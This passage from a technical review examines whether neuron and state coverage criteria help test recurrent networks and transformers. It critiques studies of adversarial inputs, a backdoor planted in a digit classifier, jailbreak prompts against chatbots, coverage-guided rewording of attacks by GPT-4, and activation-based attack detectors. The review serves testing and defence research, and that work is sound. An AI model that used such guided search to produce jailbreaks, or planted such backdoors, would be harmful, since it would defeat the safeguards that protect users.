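Du and colleagues tested DeepStellar on two versions of DeepSpeech and two digit classifiers, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a simpler relative of the LSTM. For the older version of DeepSpeech, they measured the coverage of 100 original recordings, then compared the effect of adding 1,100 slightly perturbed recordings with that of adding 1,100 adversarial ones. An attack had altered each adversarial recording until DeepSpeech transcribed it as one of 11 chosen commands.

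| Grid | Coverage of | Originals | With perturbed | With adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 directions, 10 intervals | states | 67.9% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 3 directions, 10 intervals | transitions | 23.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | states | 13.7% | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | transitions | 0.8% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 6 directions, 20 intervals | states | 1.7% | 7.2% | 13.9% |
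| 6 directions, 20 intervals | transitions | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

On the coarse grid, the two additions raised state coverage about equally. On the finer grids, the adversarial recordings raised state coverage more, though their lead in transition coverage disappeared on the finest grid. Because the two additions were the same size, this is better evidence than most early image experiments provide. The comparison still doesn't cleanly separate right from wrong outputs, because some of the perturbed recordings also had transcription errors. Du and colleagues suggest that the adversarial recordings raised coverage more because they contained more errors on average.

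The digit classifiers would have allowed a cleaner test. The researchers had made 10,000 noise samples for each network but left them out of the coverage comparison because they were all benign. Instead they added 10,000 adversarial digits to 100 originals, and the LSTM's state coverage rose from 54.6% to 81.8%. This rise could be due to the suite becoming 101 times as large, rather than to the added digits being adversarial.

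They obtained a stronger result by comparing traces one at a time. To check a recording, their detector takes DeepSpeech's transcript, has a text-to-speech program read it aloud, and measures the overlap between the two traces, meaning the number of states they share divided by the number that either visits. For an ordinary recording the traces should be similar. For an adversarial one, the transcript doesn't match what was said, so they should differ. The best grid gave an AUROC of 89% for speech and 97% for one attack on the LSTM digit classifier. AUROC is the chance that a detector finds a random adversarial input more suspicious than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. (The abstract calls the 97% "accuracy", which is a different measure.)

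These are the best results from 13 grids, and on speech several of the finest grids did no better than guessing. The benign examples were unaltered, so the detector may have partly picked up the alteration itself. Still, the result suggests that hidden states contain information about individual errors. Coverage discards much of this information because it records only whether any test has visited a state.

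### Six hours of guided search

In the main search experiment, Du and colleagues compared the guided search with random testing and with DeepTest, an existing tool guided by neuron coverage. They started from 100 correctly classified digits and ran each method five times, for six hours each time. The guided search recorded misclassified images as adversarial examples and returned correctly classified ones to the queue if they reached a new state or transition.

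| Search | LSTM: transition coverage | LSTM: adversarial examples | GRU: transition coverage | GRU: adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by states | 53.4% | 87,596 | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| Guided by transitions | 96.4% | 41,614 | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| Random | 73.9% | 2,219 | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| DeepTest | 26.2% | 300 | 21.3% | 244 |

State-guided testing found 39 times as many adversarial examples as random testing in the LSTM and 3.5 times as many in the GRU. The abstract reports only "three times more", which fits the GRU result. Every method ran for six hours, and computing coverage takes time, so the equal time limit should, if anything, have favoured random testing.

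But the number of adversarial examples did not rise with transition coverage. The state-guided search found about twice as many as the transition-guided search, with little more than half the transition coverage and less than random testing achieved. State coverage fits the results better. On the LSTM, it was 98% for both guided searches and 86% for random testing, although this cannot explain why one guided search found twice as many adversarial examples as the other.

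Part of the gain may come from returning correctly classified images to the queue, which lets the search alter them again and move several steps away from the originals. Du and colleagues do not say whether random testing could also build on its own altered images. If it always started again from the 100 originals, its images would have stayed closer to them and been easier to classify. Returning the same number of correctly classified images to the queue, but choosing them at random, would show how much of the gain comes from the queue alone. The random baseline also found nine times as many adversarial examples in the GRU as in the LSTM, which is puzzling because the two networks have almost the same accuracy and the search started from the same digits.

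Huang and colleagues later compared DeepStellar with their own tool, testRNN, generating 100,000 tests from 100 digits with each. DeepStellar found 1,588 adversarial examples when guided by states and 1,661 when guided by transitions, while testRNN found 1,778 with purely random mutation. This suggests that the choice of mutation matters at least as much as guidance, and it makes the fortyfold advantage hard to accept as a general result. It does not prove that DeepStellar's guidance is useless, because the comparison did not include DeepStellar's mutations without guidance, and the two tools may alter images differently.

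### Conditions on an LSTM's memory

Huang and colleagues define coverage directly on the parts of an LSTM rather than on a grid. Each criterion is a list of test conditions, most of which apply to one position in the input. Coverage is the share of conditions that at least one test meets.

A boundary condition requires a gate's average value to be extreme at a given word. The experiments use the forget gate. The researchers average the gate's values and rescale the result so that the lowest average seen in training becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A test covers the condition for word 450 if the rescaled average at that word is at least 0.8. For the input gate, which the researchers use as an illustration, a rescaled value of 1 means only that the gate is as open as it ever was in training, though they take it to mean that all the new information enters the memory.

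A step-wise condition requires a large change in the hidden state from one word to the next. The researchers add up the positive numbers in the hidden state and, separately, the negative ones, then measure how far each sum moves:

$$\Delta_t = |h^+_t - h^+_{t-1}| + |h^-_t - h^-_{t-1}|$$

Suppose the hidden state is (0.5, 0.1, −0.2) before the word "horrible" and (0.9, 0.1, −0.6) after it. The positive sum rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and the negative sum falls from −0.2 to −0.6, so the total change is 0.8. If changes in training ranged from 0 to 1, a change of 0.8 exceeds the threshold of 0.6 and covers the condition at that position.

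Temporal conditions describe how the memory changes over many words. The researchers combine the positive and negative sums into one number per word and follow it through part of the text. They divide this curve into five segments and label each one a, b or c for a low, medium or high average, so a text might produce the pattern "acbab". There are 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns, and each one is a condition. For film reviews, they examine positions 400 to 500, which gives about 100 boundary conditions, 100 step-wise conditions and 243 temporal ones.

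### Random against targeted mutation

testRNN can mutate inputs at random or aim at particular conditions. Targeted mutation begins at random and changes its method when coverage stops rising. It then takes a test that comes close to meeting an uncovered condition, makes many variants, keeps the closest ones, and repeats the process.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019) deliberately avoided generating tests to increase coverage directly in the first version of *testRNN*. They did not want to "game" the criteria, and cited advice from research on conventional software. When a generator aims directly at coverage, high coverage is weaker evidence that the suite is thorough. This matters less if the only purpose is to find failures.

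Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of mutation on a digit classifier, a film-review classifier, a model that predicts how well molecules dissolve in fat, and a video classifier. Both methods produced the same number of tests, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Tests | Adversarial, random | Adversarial, targeted | Step-wise coverage, random | Step-wise coverage, targeted |
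|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 226 | 244 | 52% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 10,000 | 308 | 367 | 40% | 58% |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 812 | 834 | 100% | 100% |
| Video | 10,000 | 3,613 | 4,201 | 90% | 100% |

Targeted mutation found more adversarial examples in all four models, but only 3% to 19% more. For digits, step-wise coverage almost doubled and boundary coverage rose from 57% to 100%, while the number of adversarial examples rose by 8%. Most of the failures the tool finds therefore come from mutation itself rather than from the targeting.

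Larger changes explain some of the remaining gain. The adversarial digits and videos from targeted mutation differed from their originals by 27% and 21% more, respectively, than those from random mutation. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reproduces figures from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the size of the changes may have mattered even more. In that version, targeted mutation found 63 adversarial digits in 2,000 tests and random mutation found 26, but the changes from targeted mutation were almost four times as large on average. In the later experiment, the changes were closer in size and most of the advantage disappeared.

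Film reviews, the only text in the comparison, are the exception. Targeted mutation found 19% more adversarial reviews than random mutation, even though its average change was 24% smaller. This is the best evidence in the study that targeting coverage helps. However, Huang and colleagues do not report how much the five runs varied. Targeted mutation also has to try many variants to produce one test, and if the 10,000 tests do not include the discarded variants, it ran the model far more often than random mutation did. Both methods changed reviews by replacing words with synonyms or by inserting, swapping and deleting words, and the counts do not show whether the results still read like natural reviews.

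In the 100,000-test comparison on digits, targeted mutation found 1,830 adversarial examples and random mutation found 1,778. Two random runs could easily differ by that much.

### Adversarial inputs and backdoors as additions

Huang and colleagues also tested whether defects supplied by someone else raise coverage under their criteria. They added noise samples to a suite until coverage had almost stopped rising, then added adversarial examples. Coverage rose again, so the adversarial examples met conditions that the noise samples had missed. However, this order favours the adversarial examples. If noise samples added after the adversarial examples also raised coverage, the two groups would just meet different conditions, and neither would have a special connection with the criteria.

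Their backdoor experiment has a better control. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger, here a small pattern of pixels, which makes it give the label the attacker chose. The researchers trained one normal digit classifier and one with a backdoor, which gave the attacker's label to all triggered images. For each classifier, they measured the coverage of the training images of one digit, then added either clean or triggered test images.

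In the normal classifier, triggered images raised coverage no more than clean ones did. In the backdoored classifier, clean images added no coverage, while triggered images raised step-wise coverage from 18% to 25% for the digit 0 and from 18% to 21% for 6 and 9. Temporal coverage rose by two or three percentage points, and boundary coverage did not change. The pixels alone cannot explain the rise, because the same triggered images had no such effect on the normal classifier. But the rise is very small. The step-wise figures match multiples of 1/28, and a digit image has 28 rows, so the triggered images probably met only one or two more conditions. The researchers also supplied the trigger themselves. They accept that the experiment shows only that the criteria are sensitive to backdoors, and that reliable detection would need more refined criteria.

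They also propose generating tests until coverage reaches a fixed level, then comparing how often different models fail. For two film-review models at 75% temporal coverage, 3.9% of the first model's tests were adversarial, compared with 4.7% of the second's. But the first model needed 5,841 tests to reach that level, and the second needed only 1,575. As a result, the first model had a lower failure rate but more reviews with at least one adversarial version, 138 compared with 68. Comparing the models at a fixed coverage level therefore did not settle which was more robust.

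### Searching by gradient

The methods so far alter an input and then check what happened. Guo and colleagues instead calculate which change to make. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect some quantity inside the network. FGSM applies it to the model's error, and RNN-Test applies it to the hidden state. Normally, a higher previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and a higher cell state $c_t$ go with a higher new hidden state $h_t$. RNN-Test tries to push them apart by maximising

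$$\sum_{\text{layers}} \big(h_{t-1} + c_t - h_t\big) + \sum_{k} e_k$$

where the $e_k$ are selected states that the tests have not covered yet. The second sum is the coverage term. For text, the program moves the embedding of one word or character along the gradient until another word or character becomes the nearest one, and substitutes that.

The coverage term can use either cell-state coverage or hidden-state coverage. Cell-state coverage divides the range of cell-state values into five sections and counts the sections that tests reach. Hidden-state coverage counts a hidden unit as covered when it has the largest value in its vector. Taken literally, the published formula for hidden-state coverage gives every test suite the same value, barring ties, because each vector has exactly one largest element. The software presumably counts the units that have been largest on at least one input.

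The researchers tested a spelling corrector, DeepSpeech and a language model that predicts the next word. For the first two, they report a success rate, which is the share of altered inputs on which the model did worse than on the original.

| Search | Spelling corrector | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 64.6% | 40.7% |
| Neuron coverage only | 73.6% | 10.0% |
| Hidden-state coverage only | 75.0% | 40.0% |
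| Cell-state coverage only | 77.8% | 55.0% |
| FGSM without coverage | 73.6% | 90.0% |
| FGSM with hidden-state coverage | 73.6% | 90.0% |
| FGSM with cell-state coverage | 70.8% | 90.0% |
| RNN-Test with hidden-state coverage | 73.6% | 100.0% |
| RNN-Test with cell-state coverage | 76.4% | 100.0% |

State coverage does better than neuron coverage as the only guide. For DeepSpeech, though, hidden-state coverage did no better than random changes. Cell-state coverage reached 55%, but the average error rate of the transcripts was slightly lower than for the original recordings (5.35 against 5.50). Some recordings became harder to transcribe and others easier, whereas a tester would expect a successful attack to make them harder. The DeepSpeech test set also had only 20 recordings. On the spelling corrector, the percentages for the guided searches are consistent with a total of 72 inputs, so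 those methods probably differ by a few inputs at most.

The three FGSM rows show the effect of the coverage term alone, and it did not raise the success rate on either model. DeepSpeech's transcripts got very slightly worse, with the error rate rising from 6.65 to 6.75 or 6.80. In DLFuzz, another gradient method, replacing neuron coverage with state coverage raised the success rate on DeepSpeech from 67.5% to 70% or 75%. Guo and colleagues give no success rates for RNN-Test's own search without its coverage term, so its 100% success rate on DeepSpeech could come entirely from pushing the hidden states apart.

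For the language model, the researchers report perplexity instead of a success rate. Perplexity is high when a model assigns a text low probability. The original sentences had a perplexity of 150. Random word changes raised it to 230, FGSM to 240, and RNN-Test to between 277 and 285. Higher perplexity does not necessarily mean the model made an error. In one example, RNN-Test replaced "Monday" in "black Monday" with a dollar sign, and perplexity doubled, but a good language model should assign a low probability to that change. The reported advantage of 97 percentage points over neuron coverage also comes from this model, and it concerns only how often the search managed to change a sentence at all. Neuron coverage had reached 100% after at most four inputs, so it could no longer guide the search.

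Guo and colleagues report a large lead over testRNN as well. RNN-Test turned 348 of 500 digits into adversarial examples, a rate of 69.6%, compared with 3.15% for testRNN's targeted mutation. But testRNN's rate counts every mutated image as a test, whereas RNN-Test's counts one test per digit, however long the tool works on that digit before succeeding or giving up. Because the two tools used incompatible software, the researchers also took testRNN's figures from its published results, which came from a different digit classifier. Even a fair comparison would mainly have been between a gradient search and random noise.

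### Does coverage have to correlate with adversarial examples?

Guo and colleagues conclude from their three main models that higher coverage does not reliably mean a more effective search. They found weak positive or even negative correlations between coverage and the models' performance, but do not give the figures. They still recommend coverage as a guide because, in their plots, it led to different changes from those that attacks produce.

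Huang and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion does not need to correlate strongly with adversarial examples. They expect high coverage to lower the chance of an undetected defect of any kind, as in conventional software. Adversarial examples are only one kind of defect, and a gradient attack can produce many of them from a small region of the input space. They think a tester with a limited budget should look for varied defects that are likely to occur in use, because fixing those improves reliability most. Kim and colleagues later made a similar distinction between coverage and the ability to reveal faults.

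The argument is reasonable, but it also removes much of the support for the criteria. Huang and colleagues cite the adversarial examples in their own suites as proof of "strong bug finding ability". But finding a few more adversarial examples can't be much evidence for a criterion if a weak correlation with them isn't evidence against it. They also accept that tests should reveal as many defects as possible, so failures must have some bearing on the choice of criterion.

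In their view, the evidence has to come from a wider range of defects. Researchers could plant several faults in a text classifier, such as backdoors with different trigger words and deliberately wrong training labels for a few kinds of sentence. They would then build many test suites of the same size from natural text and count the planted faults each one exposes. A coverage criterion would gain support if suites with higher coverage exposed more of the faults, and lose support if a suite with 100% coverage missed them as often as one with 60%.

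Researchers could also test whether coverage improves reliability in use. They could retrain one model on failures from a coverage-guided search and another on the same number of failures from a random search, with both searches using input changes of the same size. If the first model then made fewer errors on ordinary text, coverage would have been useful even if the guided search had found no more adversarial examples than the random one.

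## Does transformer coverage respond to errors or only to new text?

Adding adversarial examples to a test suite raises a transformer's coverage, but adding altered texts that the model still gets right raises it almost as much. Ren and colleagues showed this by using such texts as a control, which most experiments on recurrent networks lacked. In studies of chatbots, coverage similarly rises when a prompt is unlike those already in the suite, largely regardless of whether the model gives a bad answer.

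### The same number of harmless changes

Ren and colleagues tested six transformers: the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the decoders GPT-2 and Llama, and T5, which combines an encoder with a decoder. The classification tasks were to sort news articles by topic, judge film reviews, decide whether two questions are equivalent, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. The other tasks were translation and summarisation. The researchers trained each model five times and averaged the results.

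Each suite began with 5,000 test texts that the model classified correctly, split equally among the classes. The researchers then altered characters or words in these texts to make 5,000 noise samples, which the model still classified correctly, and 5,000 adversarial examples. One of the three attacks on the classifiers misspells words, another replaces them with similar words, and the third does both.

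Adversarial examples raised almost every coverage criterion that was not already at or near its maximum. BERT's neuron coverage (NC) was, with the original examples alone reaching 100% at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5. The clearest rise was in NBC, which counts activations outside the training range. On Llama-2, it rose from 45.0% to 61.6–67.5% in classification, and from 38.8% to 51.5–54.4% in translation and summarisation.

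The noise samples had nearly the same effect. The table gives the increase over the originals in percentage points, averaged over the models of each type. The last row is causality-aware coverage (CC), the share of connections between neurons in neighbouring layers for which the suite reveals a causal influence.

| Criterion | Decoders, noise | Decoders, adversarial | Encoders, noise | Encoders, adversarial | T5, noise | T5, adversarial |
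|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 bins | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| CC | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The paper's main result is that adversarial examples add only 0.32% more coverage than noise samples. Its discussion also gives 0.28%, which follows from total increases of 2.849 and 2.757 over 33 comparisons. But the increases printed in the paper add up to only 1.596 and 1.520, an average difference of about 0.23 percentage points, or 0.27 without NLC and its variant NLC+. The printed results do not explain the 0.32%. The conclusion doesn't depend on which figure is right, because in the printed results noise samples increase coverage by 95% as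 much as adversarial examples do.

Averaging over such different criteria hides some exceptions. On decoders, adversarial examples raised NC at the highest threshold by more than twice as much as noise samples did, and CC by six times as much, though from a very low level. When Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples, adversarial examples had a significantly larger effect in 16 of the 26 cases in which coverage changed. So adversarial examples probably do raise coverage slightly more than noise does.

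The higher coverage from adversarial texts need not come from the errors, however. An attack keeps altering a text until the prediction changes, whereas a noise sample only has to leave the prediction unchanged. If the adversarial texts contained more changes, or changes to more important words, they could reach more units for that reason. The researchers describe the two kinds of alteration as similar, but matching the number and position of changes text by text would have been a stricter control.

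### What ordinary text would have added

Neither addition consisted of new, unaltered texts. For NBC and SNAC, we can estimate what these would have done. Suppose that $m$ training texts determined each neuron's range and that a suite contains $n$ ordinary texts of the same kind. The highest activation among all of them is equally likely to belong to any text, so it belongs to the suite with probability

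$$\frac{n}{m+n}$$

The same holds for the lowest activation, so this probability is the coverage to expect from ordinary text. The 5,000 originals had an NBC of 45% on Llama-2 and almost 50% on BERT and T5. Those values would be expected if the activation ranges came from about 5,000 or 6,000 texts, many fewer than the training sets contain. (The paper mentions samples of 1,000 and 5,000 when it discusses such settings.) If the ranges did come from that many texts, another 5,000 ordinary texts would have raised NBC by about 17 points, compared with 19 to 22 points for the noise samples.

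Most of NBC's apparent success could therefore come from setting the range from a small sample and then adding more text. The altered texts slightly exceeded this estimate, even though they were copies of texts already in the suite, so unusual spelling or wording probably does push some activations out of range. Whether the prediction was right or wrong made hardly any difference to coverage.

### Why NLC can fall

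NLC, which measures how widely activations spread, did best in Yuan and colleagues' experiments with images. On transformers, it fell after every attack. For T5, it dropped from 0.188 to between 0.154 and 0.167, and noise samples also lowered it.

As in Kim and colleagues' example with a single neuron, tests near the mean lower the variance. In general, if $n$ tests give activations with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a further test at distance $d$ from the mean changes the variance to

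$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{n}{(n+1)^2}\,d^2$$

The first term shrinks the old variance a little because the suite now has one more test. The second adds something for the new test's distance from the mean. The total falls whenever

$$d < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}$$

Ren and colleagues print the fraction in this condition upside down, but this makes no practical difference with 5,000 tests. In a large suite, adding any test within about one standard deviation of the mean lowers the variance. If the activations follow a bell curve, about two thirds of ordinary tests fall within that range.

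An exact second copy of the whole suite would leave the variance unchanged, so the fall means the altered texts were closer together than the originals, at least in the model's averaged activations. The calculation does not use the model's prediction. Noise samples lowered NLC more than adversarial examples did in the decoders and T5, but less in the encoders.

NLC+ avoids these falls by ignoring every test that would lower the value, but its result depends on the order of the tests. Order seems to have affected this experiment. On Llama-2, NLC+ was 0.660 for the originals and 0.654 after adding the adversarial examples from one attack. It could not have fallen if the originals had been processed first, so the combined suite was presumably in a new order. If so, some of the changes in NLC+ are due to shuffling. Adversarial examples did not have a significantly larger effect than noise on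 either version of NLC.

### Ten thousand mutated texts

Coverage might still help guide a search towards errors, even if we learn little from the coverage of a finished suite. Ren and colleagues tested this with 1,000 starting texts and a program that replaces words with synonyms, changes tenses or repeats words. These changes do not always preserve the meaning. The guided search sets aside each adversarial example and queues any other new text that raises coverage, so that the program can alter it again. The search stops after 10,000 new texts.

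The researchers ran the search without coverage, with each of the three coverage criteria alone, and with all three together, where a rise in any one was enough. For translation and summarisation, they measured the fall in BLEU, a score for the overlap between the model's output and a reference text.

| Search | Adversarial texts in 10,000 | Time, classification | Fall in BLEU | Time, generation |
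|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,589 | not given | 7.11% | not given |
| NC | 1,604 | 97 s | 7.56% | 2,146 s |
| NBC | 1,815 | 115 s | 7.94% | 2,990 s |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 157 s | 7.61% | 3,842 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s | 10.65% | 7,702 s |

NC made no detectable difference. It led by 15, and if the 10,000 texts were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to about 100 between two equally good searches. NBC and SNAC led by more than that, 226 and 212. But the texts are not independent, because they all descend from the same 1,000 originals and variants of one original tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, chance would often produce a gap of up to about 330, and only the combined search's lead of 456 would exceed it.

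That lead amounts to 29% more adversarial texts than random mutation found. The paper reports this as "4.56% more", which is the difference in percentage points.

Coverage may not be responsible for all of this gain. Ren and colleagues describe the baseline as random mutation of the initial dataset and do not mention mutating the results again, so perhaps only the guided search could build up several changes in one text. The same doubt applies to Du and colleagues' experiments with recurrent networks. How many times the search changes a text depends on how many variants the program makes of each text and on the order of the queue. With ten variants of each original and a queue that runs strictly in order, the search would reach its limit before changing any text twice.

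The ranking of the searches fits this explanation. NC is often close to its maximum, so few texts can raise it and few join the queue. NBC and SNAC have much more room to rise. The search that combines all three criteria has the loosest entry rule, because a text needs to raise only one of them, and it found the most adversarial texts. The published procedure loosens the rule further by measuring coverage once for a whole batch of variants. If the batch raises coverage, every non-adversarial variant in it joins the queue, including those that added no coverage.

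Ren and colleagues attribute the combination's success to criteria that capture complementary aspects of the model. This is hard to reconcile with the definitions. NBC includes every unit that SNAC counts, so any text that raises SNAC also raises NBC. Adding SNAC to a search that already uses NBC therefore admits no additional texts, and the combined search differs from the NBC search only in admitting texts that raise NC. Yet the combined search found 230 more adversarial examples, while NC by itself gained 15. Either NC is far more useful in combination or the counts vary a lot from run to run.

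The times are also hard to judge because there is none for random mutation. At its rate of 15.89%, random mutation would need about 12,870 texts to find 2,045 adversarial ones. The combined search therefore saves time only if measuring coverage lengthens the run by less than about 29%. This is doubtful for classification, where running the model takes little time.

### Prompts that attack chatbots

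In their study of jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues set three requirements for a coverage criterion. It should ignore redundant tests, such as a reworded version of a question already in the suite. It should rise clearly when a tester adds attack prompts. And it should behave similarly across models.

The experiment began with 1,500 ordinary questions and instructions, then added 500 prompts of one kind at a time. The three kinds were reworded versions of the ordinary prompts, harmful requests asked plainly, and attack prompts, which put a harmful request into a jailbreak template. The models tested were OPT (125 million parameters), Llama-2 (7 billion), Pythia (12 billion) and Gemma-2 (27 billion).

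Their criteria included NC, NLC and three others from earlier work on image networks. Top-k neuron coverage (TKNC) is the share of neurons that rank among the most active in their layer, here the top ten, on at least one test. Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) counts the different combinations of the most active neurons across the layers, here one neuron per layer. TensorFuzz coverage (TFC) groups similar activations and counts the groups. The table gives the average growth over the four models, measured on the attention layers at the last word of the prompt.

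| Criterion | Reworded prompts | Plain harmful requests | Attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 3.16% | 6.23% | 15.23% |
| TKNC | 7.50% | 11.31% | 17.37% |
| TKNP | 33.02% | 24.58% | 32.99% |
| TFC | 24.09% | 23.33% | 45.88% |
| NLC | 2.77% | 1.68% | 44.03% |

Zhou and colleagues prefer NC and TKNC. Both grew little with reworded prompts and more with attack prompts, and their growth was similar in every model. NLC separated the two kinds of prompt most sharply on average, but its growth with attack prompts ranged from 5% on Llama-2 to 109% on OPT. On the feed-forward layers, NC grew by only 2.96% with attack prompts.

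TKNP is little more than a count of the prompts. Each of the 1,500 ordinary prompts formed its own pattern in OPT and Llama-2, so adding 500 prompts of any kind can raise the count by at most 33.3%. The smaller rise for plain harmful requests corresponds to 370 new patterns in each model, so about 130 of the 500 requests were probably repeats. The source collection pairs each attack prompt with the request inside it, and several templates may have used the same request. Repeats limit the growth of every criterion, which makes the comparison between plain requests and attacks less even than it looks.

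Even without this problem, the attack prompts differ from ordinary ones in subject as well as in their effect on the model, and the templates make them unusual in form. A control could put harmless questions into the same templates. If these also raised NC by 15%, the template would explain the result. The study includes neither this control nor a suite with 500 additional ordinary prompts.

Zhou and colleagues' figures suggest that the form of a prompt strongly affects coverage. NC rose by 24% with attack prompts on Pythia, more than on any other model, although Pythia had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that unusual templates and instructions may explain the increase in models without safety training. These could also explain the increase in the other models.

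Measurements at later words are also evidence against a link between coverage and harmful answers. The researchers measured how much more coverage grew with attack prompts than with reworded ones, and tracked this difference over the next ten words or word pieces of the output. In the three larger models, the difference became much smaller. If coverage were detecting the harmful answer, we would expect the difference to grow as that answer took shape. The researchers suggest that it shrank because larger models write more varied answers, which makes all the suites look alike. It would also shrink if the measurements mainly reflected the wording of the prompt.

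### Telling prompts apart

Activations contain information about the kind of prompt. Zhou and colleagues recorded Llama-2's hidden states for 200 prompts of each kind and clustered them without using the labels. At the fourth of the 32 blocks, plain harmful requests and attack prompts still formed one cluster. By the last block they had separated, while ordinary prompts and their reworded versions stayed together throughout.

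The researchers then trained a small classifier on 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 attack prompts to detect attacks from the number of active neurons in each block's attention layer. On six test sets, three of which contained kinds of attack absent from the training data, its average accuracy was 95% for OPT, 94% for Llama-2 and 92% for Pythia. The average gives a set of 50 prompts the same weight as a set of 817. It also hides the Pythia version's false alarms on one harmless collection, where it flagged 18% of the questions as attacks.

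This detector uses neuron activations, as neuron coverage does, but it doesn't measure coverage. It is trained on labelled examples to recognise attacks, and it classifies each prompt separately, regardless of what the rest of the test suite has exercised. A classifier trained only on the text of the same prompts might do as well, but the study doesn't test one. It does compare the detector with several existing defences, including a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability.

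More importantly, recognising an attack is different from finding a failure. Suppose a tester has 100 attack prompts and a model refuses 80 of them. A perfect attack detector would flag all 100, so it wouldn't help the tester find the 20 that worked. It would also miss an ordinary question that the model answered dangerously. To show that activations reveal failures, an experiment has to compare successful attacks with failed ones, preferably built from the same templates. Zhou and colleagues sent the same prompts to all four models, so some of their "attack" cases presumably ended in a refusal or a harmless reply.

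The same objection applies to their test of prioritization. They set a threshold at the average amount of coverage that a reworded prompt adds, and treated any prompt above it as worth testing. On Llama-2, 97.8% of attack prompts fell above the threshold and 83.4% of reworded prompts fell below it. The threshold separates the two groups well, but the groups are again defined by the kind of prompt.

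One of their experiments did count successful attacks. In every round, GPT-4 reworded five starting attacks ten times each. The guided version continued with whichever rewording raised Llama-2's coverage most, and the control version chose at random. After five rounds and 250 prompts each, the guided version had produced 32 successful attacks and the control 12. These figures treat the published counts as running totals, since they never fall.

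This looks like the study's best result for coverage, but part of the guided version's lead arose before coverage had any influence. The guided version was ahead by six successes to two after the first round, when, as the researchers describe the procedure, both versions were still rewording the same five starting prompts. In the later rounds alone, it still had a considerable lead of 26 to 10. However, every prompt descends from one of those five, so a single lucky choice early on could account for many of the later successes. The researchers call the experiment preliminary.

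### Starting from harmful prompts

Zhou and colleagues always started with ordinary prompts, so any attack they added was also a new kind of text. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, instead started with a basic suite of plain harmful requests. They added the same number of prompts from one of four groups: more such requests, reworded versions of those already present, harmless prompts, or successful attacks. They applied the five criteria from the earlier study to 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, using requests from two collections, SorryBench and ORBench.

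They also proposed their own criteria, called RACC. These measure coverage only along the 64 directions in which the model's hidden states vary most across 100 harmful prompts. The table gives the average growth for both sets of criteria.

| Added to harmful requests | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 8.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 11.0% |
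| Reworded requests | 7.8% | 21.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.6% | 43.3% | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Successful attacks | 9.6% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Averaged over the five neuron criteria, harmless prompts raised coverage two to three times as much as successful attacks did. This average mixes very different scales, and NC had almost no room to rise because the basic suite already covered 99% to 100%. But each of the five criteria rose more with harmless prompts in both collections. Together with the earlier study, this is strong evidence that neuron coverage responds to text unlike what is already in the suite, whether that means attack prompts added to ordinary questions or ordinary questions added to harmful requests.

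Wei and colleagues consider it a defect that harmless prompts increase neuron coverage, since such prompts are invalid as safety tests. Someone who wants coverage to measure breadth could reply that harmless prompts should count because they exercise parts of the model that harmful ones do not. Neither view supports treating growth in neuron coverage as a sign of failures.

Successful attacks can also be compared with the additional harmful requests, which are similar in subject. On average, the attacks raised coverage slightly more under the neuron criteria. But the additional requests raised it more for Vicuna on SorryBench, and for a larger Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters on both collections.

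RACC does better by this standard. Harmless prompts barely increase its coverage, which is expected because its directions come from harmful prompts. When Wei and colleagues took the directions from two categories of harm and tested prompts from two others, coverage was 25% lower than for prompts from the original categories. RACC's coverage therefore also depends on a prompt's subject, though a safety tester chooses which subjects count.

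Two further experiments used coverage to rank batches of candidate prompts. In the first, half the candidates were useful harmful requests and the rest were reworded or harmless. After the researchers selected half of the SorryBench batches by neuron coverage, only 25% of the selected prompts were useful, whereas random selection would give about 50%.

The second experiment comes closer to separating inputs that make the model fail from other inputs, because all the candidates were attacks, 70% of which failed. Wei and colleagues measured how early the successful attacks appeared in the ranking, on a scale where a random order scores about 0.5 and higher is better. Neuron coverage scored 0.56, slightly better than chance, and the RACC criteria scored between 0.66 and 0.70. However, each batch contained a single category of harm, and models resist some categories better than others. Part of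 neuron coverage's small advantage may therefore come from choosing categories on which the model is weak, rather than from recognising the individual prompts that make it fail.

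## Does coverage pick out ordinary misclassifications?

Text classifiers misclassify ordinary texts as well as adversarial ones. A company that receives thousands of reviews a day can't label them all, so it would like to know which ones its model probably got wrong. In the experiments so far, choosing texts by coverage is seldom much better than choosing them at random, and one common criterion ranks misclassified reviews among the last to be labeled.

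### Sentences from a template

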